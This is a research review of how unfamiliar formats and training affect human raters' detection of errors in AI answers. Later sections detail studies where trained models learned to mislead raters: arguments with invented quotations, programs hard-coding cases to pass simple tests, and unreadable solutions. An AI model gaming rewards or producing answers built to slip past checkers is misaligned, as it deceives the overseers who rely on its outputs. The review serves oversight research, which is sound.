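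Defenders of the original result suggested that hard fonts help only able people, who have something to gain from thinking longer. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this when they looked at Yale students, scores on an intelligence test, or people who could solve all three problems with a hint. The harder font slowed people down slightly, from 50 to 53 seconds in the four experiments that recorded time, but people may read more slowly without thinking more deeply. Other work that Meyer and colleagues cite found that hard fonts didn't widen people's pupils, a common sign of mental effort, or make them less confident in their answers.

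In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) ran three studies in which some questions contained both a false premise and a second error, such as a typing mistake or a missing word. The second error seemed to distract people from the false premise, and the studies gave no clear evidence that noticing it led to deeper reading. An odd notation could also distract raters from errors if it takes up their available attention.

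Laziness is not the main cause of the Moses illusion either. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested 914 people in four experiments, where one answer option said that the question could not be answered. The illusion persisted even when they offered high payments for correct answers. Speckmann's (2022) dissertation, which includes these experiments, concludes that money reduced the illusion little, if at all. How often errors occur may matter more. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, participants were better at catching false premises when these were more common. If raters do the same, they may miss a larger share of a model's errors as it improves and makes fewer of them.

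People who miss an error sometimes have a vague sense of it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 people 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a false premise. Participants first had five seconds to answer while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, which left little capacity for careful thought. They then saw the question again and answered with no time limit. They spotted 20% of the false premises on the first answer and 36% on the second. Nearly half of those who caught an error on the second answer had already caught it on the first.

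After each quick answer, participants said how confident they were. Average confidence was 90% for correct answers to sound questions and 72% when they had missed a false premise. The doubt was strongest among people who went on to correct themselves. Those who never found the error were only slightly less confident than usual, and that difference was no longer statistically significant when Beucler and colleagues left out "don't know" answers. People who missed a false premise also felt less doubt the more convincing it was. Asking raters how sure they are would therefore probably help least with the errors that are hardest to see.

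### Approving what one cannot follow

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) studied text that readers could see clearly but might not understand. He recruited 200 Americans online who had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research. Each read the summaries of two published papers, one on how islanders share food and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

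Eriksson ended one of the two summaries, chosen at random, with an extra sentence adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and included an equation with undefined symbols. Neither summary otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants still rated the summary with the equation 4.7 points higher on average than the one without it.

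The average hides large differences between fields. The intervals in this table are calculated from Eriksson's published averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
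| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not impressed by the equation. Eriksson's summary of the experiment says the same about medicine, but the 16 people with medical degrees are too few to show this, and the true effect among them could be as large as in the humanities. The effect was largest in the mixed group, but that group was also small, so the exact size of the effect means little.

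Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among participants who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. This suggests that knowing the notation matters more than general reading experience, which fits the idea that what counts as unfamiliar depends on the rater. But people choose their degrees, so the degree groups may differ in ways other than mathematical training, as Eriksson acknowledges. Participants could also have seen that the sentence was out of place without knowing any algebra, by asking what "sequential effects" had to do with sharing fish, and some may never have tried to understand it.

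Eriksson's experiment used only one equation and two summaries. Eriksson cites a related 2008 experiment in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations with added neuroscience more satisfying, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse. In both experiments, specialist material impressed people outside the specialism, but participants did not have to decide whether an answer was correct.

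Eriksson suggests that people may hold mathematics and neuroscience in undeserved awe, or that they may be impressed by whatever they do not understand. The second possibility resembles what the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called the guru effect in a 2010 essay. Readers normally assume that what a trusted author writes is worth the effort of reading. When they cannot make sense of a passage, they can lower their opinion of the author or conclude that the passage must be deep. If they trust the author enough, they conclude that it is deep, and its obscurity then raises their opinion of the author. They cannot discover their mistake by checking the passage against what they know, because they have not worked out what it claims. Admirers may also treat each other's respect as further evidence, so that the author's reputation grows without anyone having understood the work.

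The guru effect requires readers to trust the author as well as find the text obscure, and Eriksson did not vary how much participants trusted the author. Participants did have some reason for trust, since the summaries came from good journals and were competently written apart from the added sentence. Trust may similarly affect how raters judge a language model. A rater who has seen the model answer many questions correctly could give it the benefit of the doubt on a passage in strange notation, while one who has just caught it in a simple mistake might not.

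Faint print can lower belief slightly while a meaningless equation raises esteem, partly because readers blame the difficulty on different things. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" in pale yellow may take the effort as a sign that the claim is unfamiliar. Song and Schwarz expect this effect to vanish if readers notice that the print is causing the difficulty. Someone lost in an equation can instead blame a difficult subject or their own lack of training, neither of which counts against the author.

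### A hard font and an unknown notation

A review by Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the text, from the ease of understanding it. A difficult font mainly affects perceptual fluency. Making out the words takes a few seconds longer, but the reader can then check them as well as anyone else. The fonts in these experiments were also not very hard to read. Students who tried out Song and Schwarz's Brush Script rated it 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

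Readers can see an unknown notation clearly without understanding it. Extra time helps only if they can work out the symbols, and someone who cannot has nothing to check. An AI answer in an unfamiliar format is closer to unknown notation than to a hard-to-read font, so Eriksson's experiment is more relevant than the much larger body of work on print. The null results of Meyer and colleagues do not show that notation is harmless, and the better detection that Song and Schwarz found gives little reason to expect that notation will make raters more careful.

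The match with Eriksson's equation is also imperfect, because no amount of work would have made that equation meaningful in its new place, whereas the pencil template makes sense and defines all its symbols. Given enough time, a rater who remembers some school algebra can decode the template and find the slip. How such a text affects judgement probably depends on the deadline. It may be no worse than a tiresome font for a rater who has ten minutes, but as opaque as the equation for one who has 45 seconds.

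Vogel and colleagues' results suggest a reason to expect distrust instead. People's judgements of truth depended much more on how easily they understood the meaning than on how easily they saw the words, so a notation that obscures the meaning might reduce belief in an answer more than faint print does. But the researchers made some statements easier to understand by repeating their content, and did not make any harder to understand. Repetition also gives people some evidence for a claim, since they have heard it before.

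Unfamiliarity and difficulty are hard to separate, even in research on fonts. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, note that the hard-to-read materials in a well-known study of learning were also unusual, so they may have attracted attention because they stood out rather than because they were hard to read. In their own experiments, harder fonts did not improve learning. If novelty makes people read more carefully, its effect should fade as a format becomes common. Raters could then be careful with the first few templates and relaxed about the hundredth, by which time they might also have learned to read the notation. Following the same raters over many sessions would show whether they become less careful faster than they learn the notation.

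None of these experiments gave people correct and wrong versions of the same worked answer in both a familiar and an unfamiliar notation, so they don't measure how notation affects people's ability to tell the two versions apart. Eriksson compared a meaningless equation with no equation, but not with a meaningful one, so the experiment shows how mathematics affects esteem but not whether people can tell good mathematics from bad. The truth experiments used short trivia statements that participants mostly could not check by reasoning. In Song and Schwarz's experiments, each student answered just one sound and one flawed question, on different subjects.

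## Which formats raters prefer and in which they find errors

Studies of how people judge AI answers are closer to a rater's task than studies that use trivia statements or trick questions. Some record which of two answers people choose, as in the comparisons used to train reward models, and others record whether people find an error.

### The pull of familiar formatting

Early work on bias in ratings focused on length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, also examined features such as bold type, lists, emojis, links and exclamation marks. They began with existing judgements, including about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and the winners more often contained bold type, lists and exclamation marks. As a judge, GPT-4 showed the same preferences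 more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. These counts cannot show that anyone chose an answer for its bold type, because better models may use more of it.

To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues removed one feature, such as bold type, from an answer and had AI judges choose between the two versions. They did not give this test to people. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. Five of the six other judges, all openly available models, preferred bold type in at least 77% of pairs.

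A small number of biased comparisons gave a reward model a strong preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with lists from a dataset, then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Language models trained with biased reward models used more lists and bold type, especially when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. Even a reward model trained on comparisons without lists or bold type pushed a language model towards both.

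The link between format and winning is weaker in more recent votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. They adjusted for some models winning more often than others. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% higher when they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds means winning about 53% of the time. In that fuller analysis, lists had no clear association with winning and code blocks had a very small one. Bold type also mattered less in conversations that had lasted several turns. Perhaps people who read more rely less on it, but users chose whether to continue a conversation, so other differences between those who continued and those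 who stopped could explain this.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 controlled pairs per feature. AI judges and reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the formatted version of identical content only 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time. That comparison used just 30 pairs. People seem to favour common formatting at least slightly, but how strongly is uncertain.

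Reward models and people disagreed much more about jargon. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Reward models preferred the jargon far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The reward models' training data may partly explain this. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and the reward models may have exaggerated this slight preference.

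Jargon resembles an unfamiliar notation more than the other features in these studies do, although it concerns wording rather than layout. A reward model could therefore push a language model towards text that people find hard to follow, even if people shown both versions would not choose the harder one.

Ratings mostly favour what is already familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that human preference data favour familiar text and that AI judges favour text that is easy for them to predict. Bold type and lists are familiar to anyone who uses chatbots. *SteerRM* (2026) also found features inside reward models that respond to formatting such as bold markers and that carried over from one reward model to another. Reward models may have nothing comparable for a notation that hardly appears in their data. Training on such ratings seems more likely to produce tidy lists than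 Greek letters in place of ordinary sums, which counts against the concern about unfamiliar formats.

A preference for formatting harms accuracy only when it outweighs correctness. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes chose worse content because it was in bold. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which tests reward models for this mistake by pairing correct and wrong answers in short, detailed, and detailed and formatted styles. A reward model that relies on appearance scores well when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and badly when the wrong one does. Having people choose between correct answers can't show whether they make the same mistake, so researchers have to include answers with errors.

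### Six formats for the same problem

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants GPT-5's solutions in six formats. The simplest were a direct answer and step-by-step text. Another showed several separately generated solutions and how far they agreed. The other three had more structure: a plan and then its execution, a series of smaller questions answered in order, and a general template then applied to the problem. Like the abstract solution to the pencil problem, the template format defines a general method before filling in the numbers.

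The problems came from three standard test sets of school arithmetic, factual questions that require combining several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

In the error task, each participant read one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained an error and others did not. Participants chose the step where they thought the error was, "No error", or "I cannot determine". In this table, an answer is flagged if the participant chose a step or "I cannot determine". The d′ values are calculated from the published counts, treating unflagged answers as approved.

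| Format | Votes for most helpful | Correct answers flagged | Flawed answers flagged | Right step, when a step was named | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 2.9 |
| Step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2.8 |
| Several solutions | 0 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 2.7 |
| Plan, then execution | 13 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 2.6 |
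| Smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 2.2 |
| Template, then application | 7 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 2.7 |

With step-by-step text, participants chose the right step 95.5% of the time when they named one, and the false alarm rate was 7.7%. With the template, they chose the right step 52.2% of the time, and the false alarm rate was 17.4%. The plan format received the most votes for overall helpfulness, but participants did about as badly with it as with the template, at 57.1% and 19.2%. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check simpler ones better.

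The counts support only part of this conclusion. Participants flagged 92–96% of the flawed answers in every format, but how often they could locate the error differed between formats. The difference in location between step-by-step text and the template is hard to attribute to chance. The difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance, since it comes from two of 26 responses in one format and four of 23 in the other. The d′ values are also imprecise, because participants missed only one to three errors in each format, but they give no sign that the template made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

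The gap between preferred and checkable formats is also smaller than it sounds. Participants preferred the plan format to step-by-step text by 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, they most often chose the smaller questions (13 votes) and step-by-step text (10), the two formats in which they had located errors best. People may also want other things from a format, such as an overview of the approach.

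The detection rate may be high partly because each participant saw the same problem six times and could find the error in a flawed version by comparing it with a sound one. Random order spreads this help across the formats, but the help could still hide a difference between them that would appear if people saw each problem only once. Raters usually have fewer versions to compare.

The planted errors may also have differed between formats. Lim and colleagues used nine problems for the error task. For the three factual ones, they planted errors only in the smaller questions and the template. This difference cannot fully explain the template's poor result, because participants found the step with the error 90.5% of the time in the smaller questions.

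A follow-up question about the type of error gives a stronger reason for doubt. Among participants who found the step containing the error, 10 of 21 with step-by-step text classified the error as the researchers had, compared with 2 of 12 with the template format and none of 12 with the plan format. Errors in the template and plan formats may have been harder to classify for reasons unrelated to layout. The template system also started with 21 stored templates for mathematical problems, which may not have suited factual questions or logic puzzles.

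Each format came from a different prompt, so the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail. Length alone might affect how often raters notice errors. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge AI explanations of 42 to 150 words. They estimated that people recognised wrong answers 25% of the time when the explanation was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. But only seven answers were wrong, so differences between the questions could have produced this pattern.

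Lim and colleagues recruited the participants in courses taught by the lead researcher, and students may check arithmetic and logic differently from paid raters. Their ratings on a separate problem still offer a clue about how people react to a difficult format. The students rated the template the hardest format to understand, at 3.1 out of 5 compared with 4.1 for step-by-step text, but their willingness to rely on it was 3.5, higher than for the direct answer (3.3) and not far below step-by-step text (4.0). They were about equally inclined to verify the template and the step-by-step text. In this group, difficulty seems to have caused some distrust but not outright rejection.

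### Graphs and code with extra help

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that less conventional displays can make errors easier to find. They randomly assigned students to see solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four displays, and analysed the results of 125 students. One group saw plain text, and the others saw interactive text, a code-like display that showed how each variable changed, or a graph with arrows linking each value to the calculation that used it.

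Each participant judged ten solutions and, for any they thought wrong, named the faulty step. There was no time limit.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code-like display | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

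The figures for correct verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. Someone who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The interactive displays may have made people better at finding errors or just more willing to reject answers, and one correct solution per person is too few to tell which. The figures for identifying the faulty step are more informative, since rejecting every solution does not help anyone find that step.

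The graph and the code-like notation may not be why raters located errors better. All three interactive displays put the problem beside the solution, summarised the important numbers, gave each variable its own colour and had controls for moving through the steps. Interactive text, which had these features but kept the reasoning in ordinary language, raised the share of faulty steps found by 13 percentage points. Switching from interactive text to the graph added 6 more points, and switching from it to the code-like display added less than 1. Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in correct verdicts among the three interactive displays.

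The reported significance tests need some caution because they give the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, and at least two of these are probably copying errors. The percentages still suggest that the colours, summary and controls accounted for most of the benefit, but every interactive group had all three, so it is unknown which of them helped.

The experiment also shows that an unusual display need not hide errors. Most students had probably never seen arithmetic as a coloured graph, yet they found the faulty step more often in the graph than in plain text. But these were university students checking problems meant for schoolchildren, with about a minute for each solution, so they could have worked out many of the answers themselves.

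### Steps that expose some flaws but not others

Arithmetic errors are usually on a particular line, but flaws in a business analysis may be harder to point to, especially when the AI has left something out. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals who had never worked as programmers or data scientists to find flaws in AI analyses of a television company's sales. The participants saw explanations in ordinary language rather than the underlying code.

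Ten participants read these explanations as paragraphs. In a later survey, 18 others read versions divided into clear steps. Half of these versions also listed two alternatives for each step. Virk and Liu warned everyone that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the best performers, so participants had good reason to be careful.

In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants who read paragraphs noticed this, compared with eight of the nine who read separate steps. When the steps also came with alternatives, only four of nine noticed. Virk and Liu found no other flaw for which dividing the text into steps helped substantially. The improvement from paragraphs to steps was the largest among many flaws, and the groups were small, so it could be partly or wholly due to chance.

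The result is plausible, because separating the steps let readers compare the single price with the range in the question. But this layout cannot show a step that the AI never took. Participants in the paragraph survey noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions, and most did not object when an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays. Noticing this omission required knowledge of marketing, which they had, rather than statistics.

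Listing alternatives was meant to prompt this kind of thinking. It may have done so on four of the eight tasks, where participants who saw alternatives named the most flaws, although the alternatives rarely concerned those flaws. On three of the other four tasks, participants named more flaws without the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that technical options overwhelmed some readers when the real flaw was simple. Extra structure can therefore help people check an answer or confuse them with more material.

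### Separating structure from novelty

The three experiments varied different kinds of structure, which may be why their results appear to conflict. In Lim and colleagues' step-by-step text and smaller questions, each part of the solution led directly to the next, and participants usually identified the part containing the error. Solutions in the plan and template formats described a method and then carried it out, so an error could involve two places. A participant who pointed to the calculation when the planted error was in the plan would have seen the problem but received no credit for locating it. Zhou and colleagues' graph, by contrast, linked each result to the numbers it came from. Structure probably helps people find a faulty step when it puts everything they need to check that step in one place, as the numbered solution to the pencil problem does with 7, 24 and 158.

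None of the three experiments measured how familiar participants were with the formats. Lim and colleagues asked about programming, comfort with technical reading and use of AI tools, but not whether participants had seen solutions with a separate plan or template before. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the code-like display demanded extra effort from students who were not used to code, but they did not test this. Virk and Liu chose people without professional experience in data science, who were often unfamiliar with the methods but surely familiar with text divided into steps.

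The template may have been hard to check because it was new to raters, because it was abstract or because its errors were ambiguous. Practice would solve only the first problem. The graph was probably new to raters too, but the whole display helped them more than any difficulty in learning to read the graph hindered them.

The solutions were also short, averaging fewer than four steps in Lim and colleagues' study and ranging from four to seven in Zhou and colleagues'. People may rely more on appearance when there is too much to check. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that evaluators relied more on form and fluency as tasks became denser, and accepted some well-written wrong answers. This is weak evidence about format because the researchers changed the rating forms along with the tasks.

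Training usually bases the reward on raters' verdicts, not on whether they locate the error. If verdicts like those in Lim and colleagues' experiment determined the reward, step-by-step text would earn more than the template. Participants approved 92% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones in step-by-step text, compared with 83% and 4% in the template. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore have 59% of its answers approved in step-by-step text and 51% in the template.

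However, approval rates could depend on whether the rating form includes an option for uncertainty. Participants chose "I cannot determine" for three of the 27 flawed templates and for none of the 24 flawed solutions in step-by-step text. Those three responses count as rejections here. If the form had offered only approval or rejection and these participants had chosen approval, the approval rate for flawed templates would have been 15% instead of 4%.

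## Whether training has produced answers that are harder to check

Wen and colleagues had people judge models' computer programs and answers to reading questions, from before and after training. Later papers often cite the results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. A late-2025 critique disputes that this training was ordinary.

### The same model before and after training

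The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem to determine whether a program is correct. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned small open models, with 7 billion parameters, on examples of each task and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

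For the reading task, they tried two reward models in separate runs. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had judged programs mostly by running simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so during training a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule matched the raters' later verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the raters matched each other (0.63).

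Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated answers in the reading task. They could consult the passage and had 3 minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues had dropped ten recruits from each group after a trial round, including people who accepted any argument in the model's output. The remaining raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which outputs came from the trained model.

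| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. The last column gives the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting. The rise therefore cannot come from the trained model failing on a different, harder set of questions. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

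Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, did worse on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Nor does a lack of effort, since raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The evidence on programs is the weakest, because it comes from ten raters and the increase in wrong verdicts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

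Wen and colleagues do not report how often raters approved correct answers, so readers cannot calculate sensitivity (d′) from their figures. Raters may have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, more lenient, or both.

In the reading task, the trained model became more persuasive without using an unfamiliar format. Before training, its wrong answers were often easy to spot, for example because they began by defending choice A and ended by defending B. After training, the model defended one choice throughout, using invented or selectively chosen evidence. For a question about funding open-access journals, it included many apparent quotations, with sums such as "$1.7 billion/year". The rater agreed with the wrong answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason. Quotations and figures are very familiar formats, and the increases in false positives were larger in this task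 than for programs.

### Less readable programs

The programs are more relevant to the concern about unfamiliar formats. After training, the model's wrong programs contained fewer helper functions (short named blocks of code that each do one job) and had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Wen and colleagues argue that raters gave up on following the logic and relied on simple tests, which the trained model's programs tended to pass.

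One of their examples uses an array of 1s and −1s and a series of queries, each about a stretch of the array. For each query, the program should print 1 if some rearrangement of the whole array makes the numbers in that stretch add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. The program the model wrote before training sorts the array and passes each query to a helper function called "check", which checks only whether the two numbers at the ends of the stretch cancel out and returns 1 if they do. For the array −1, 1, 1 and a query about all three positions, it returns 1, although three such numbers can never add up to zero. The mistake is easy to see because the code that decides the answer is only a few lines long.

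The program written after training has no helper function. It sorts the queries by where their stretches end, keeps a running total as it moves through the array, and answers queries in a nested loop. It doesn't account for rearranging the array, and it prints the answers in sorted order rather than the order in which the queries were given. It passes 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. Yet raters easily found the error in the earlier program, while the later one passed every test they wrote for it.

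A very small test would have exposed the error in the later program. Working through the printed code by hand shows that it always answers 0 when a stretch reaches the end of the array. Given the array 1, −1 and a query about both positions, it prints 0, but the correct answer is 1. A rater whose examples all had the answer 0 would have missed the error. Someone who understood the code could have chosen a test that revealed it, so hard-to-read code can also make testing less effective.

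This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The model was rewarded when its programs passed simple tests, so they would probably have fooled more raters even if they had been readable. Wen and colleagues observed wrong programs from the trained model that passed all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. A rater who relied only on tests would therefore approve more wrong programs after this training. Researchers could measure how much the layout contributed by rewriting the trained model's programs with clear helper functions, without changing what they do, and giving both versions to raters.

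It is also unlikely that training favoured complicated code because people failed to check it. The reward depended only on what a program printed for two tests, so two programs that behaved identically received the same reward, however clearly they were written. The complexity must have come from something else, such as a tendency to add special cases to pass easy tests. In another example, about fitting points onto two parallel lines, the trained model's program begins by printing "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, then works through many nested conditions. It passed all three of the rater's tests but only 32.6% of the official ones.

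### Missing passages and a limit on length

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reran part of the training. They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of reading questions, regardless of the passage.

Chandna and colleagues found two causes for concern in the reading task. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only part of the passage, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86–88% of them did not contain enough information to settle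 the question. Without that information, a model can seldom do better than guess and make the guess sound convincing.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both models. This required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and they also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to just over 70%. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

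Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in their simulations entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs does not quite support this. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy was hardly better than guessing, but it no longer fell during training. Changing the model or prompts was apparently enough to stop the decline. This does not show that the arguments had become harmless, because accuracy barely changed in the original study either, while people's approval of wrong answers rose. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of that study with human raters.

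Chandna and colleagues are more tentative in their criticism for programs. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A program that ran over the limit would be incomplete and fail its tests, which could push the model towards dense code. A model that had seen only part of a problem might also add complicated code to handle cases that the missing part might contain. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programs.

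The printed examples fit the second suggestion better than the first. In both the array problem and the parallel-lines problem, the trained model's program has more lines than the original, so the model was not simply shortening its code. But two examples chosen to illustrate a point are not enough to decide between the suggestions. Anyone who has all the programs could easily compare their lengths.

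### The reply and what remains

The version of Chandna and colleagues' critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who describe their work as a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a fault in order to study it. They say they used flawed rewards by design, but never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

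Nobody asked the model to deceive, unlike in studies that plant deceptive behaviour on purpose. But the setup goes too far in imitating hurried raters. A rater with three minutes can at least look for a quotation in the passage, while these reward models had no passage to search. Cutting the model's own copy of the passage does not imitate any weakness in raters, and it prevents the model from finding the right answer. The original paper mentions neither problem and calls its training a "standard RLHF pipeline". Later readers have accepted this label. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), for example, describes the result as models learning to mislead evaluators without being trained to.

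The critique does not affect the human measurements. Raters approved many more wrong outputs from the trained models, even though they had the full passage. The flawed rewards were probably part of the cause, because Wen and colleagues ran a control that instead rewarded choosing the right answer in reading and passing all the tests in programming. Correctness improved, and on 160 of the original questions the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The paper does not state whether the control used the same shortened texts and the same limit on program length. If it did, those limits alone cannot explain why raters missed so many more errors in the main experiment.

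The broader claim, that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, is now much weaker. The reading experiments show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. This may well happen in practice, for instance when a model answers questions about documents that no rater has time to open, but a developer who noticed it would try to fix it. The programming experiment was less affected by missing information. However, its reward came from tests and not from anyone's reaction to the code, so it shows what happens when training imitates one habit of raters.

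The study also does not show that the model internally represented its answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but here it did little better than guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions that when a probe does not transfer to a new task, the model may still represent its errors in some other way.

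No known study has repeated the comparison with human raters after fixing the training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied a related question and found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common. These changes are in wording and content rather than layout, and satisfaction scores do not measure whether anyone looked for an error and missed it.

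Two studies from 2026 measured how well people check answers under controlled conditions. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* gave 65 volunteers 20 seconds to judge whether a text matched an image, and used their accuracy and speed to sort the items by how hard they were to verify. *Justified or Just Convincing?* had 19 students judge answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with a justification and some without, mainly to find out which AI judges behave most like people. Either method could be useful in a replication, but neither study repeats Wen and colleagues' comparison.

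### Strange solutions without a rater to please

Training can make answers harder to check even when the model isn't rewarded for convincing anyone. Before trying to train models to write checkable solutions, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. A program compared the answer with the key, and no rater or reward model read the working.

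The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible but still ended in the right number. Eventually they grew so long that they hit the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Kirchner and colleagues then showed raters solutions from the start of training, from step 3,000 and from step 7,000. Each rater had 45 seconds per solution and saw equal numbers of correct and wrong ones from each stage, so the model's growing accuracy could not directly affect the comparison. The full study, which also covered models trained in other ways, had 75 raters and produced 15,983 judgements, excluding four raters who did no better than chance. Raters could reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they came from the start of training, but were noticeably less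 accurate on those from the later stages and needed more time to reach a correct verdict.

The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong. According to the approval formula, those are also the problems where a format that hides errors has the greatest advantage.

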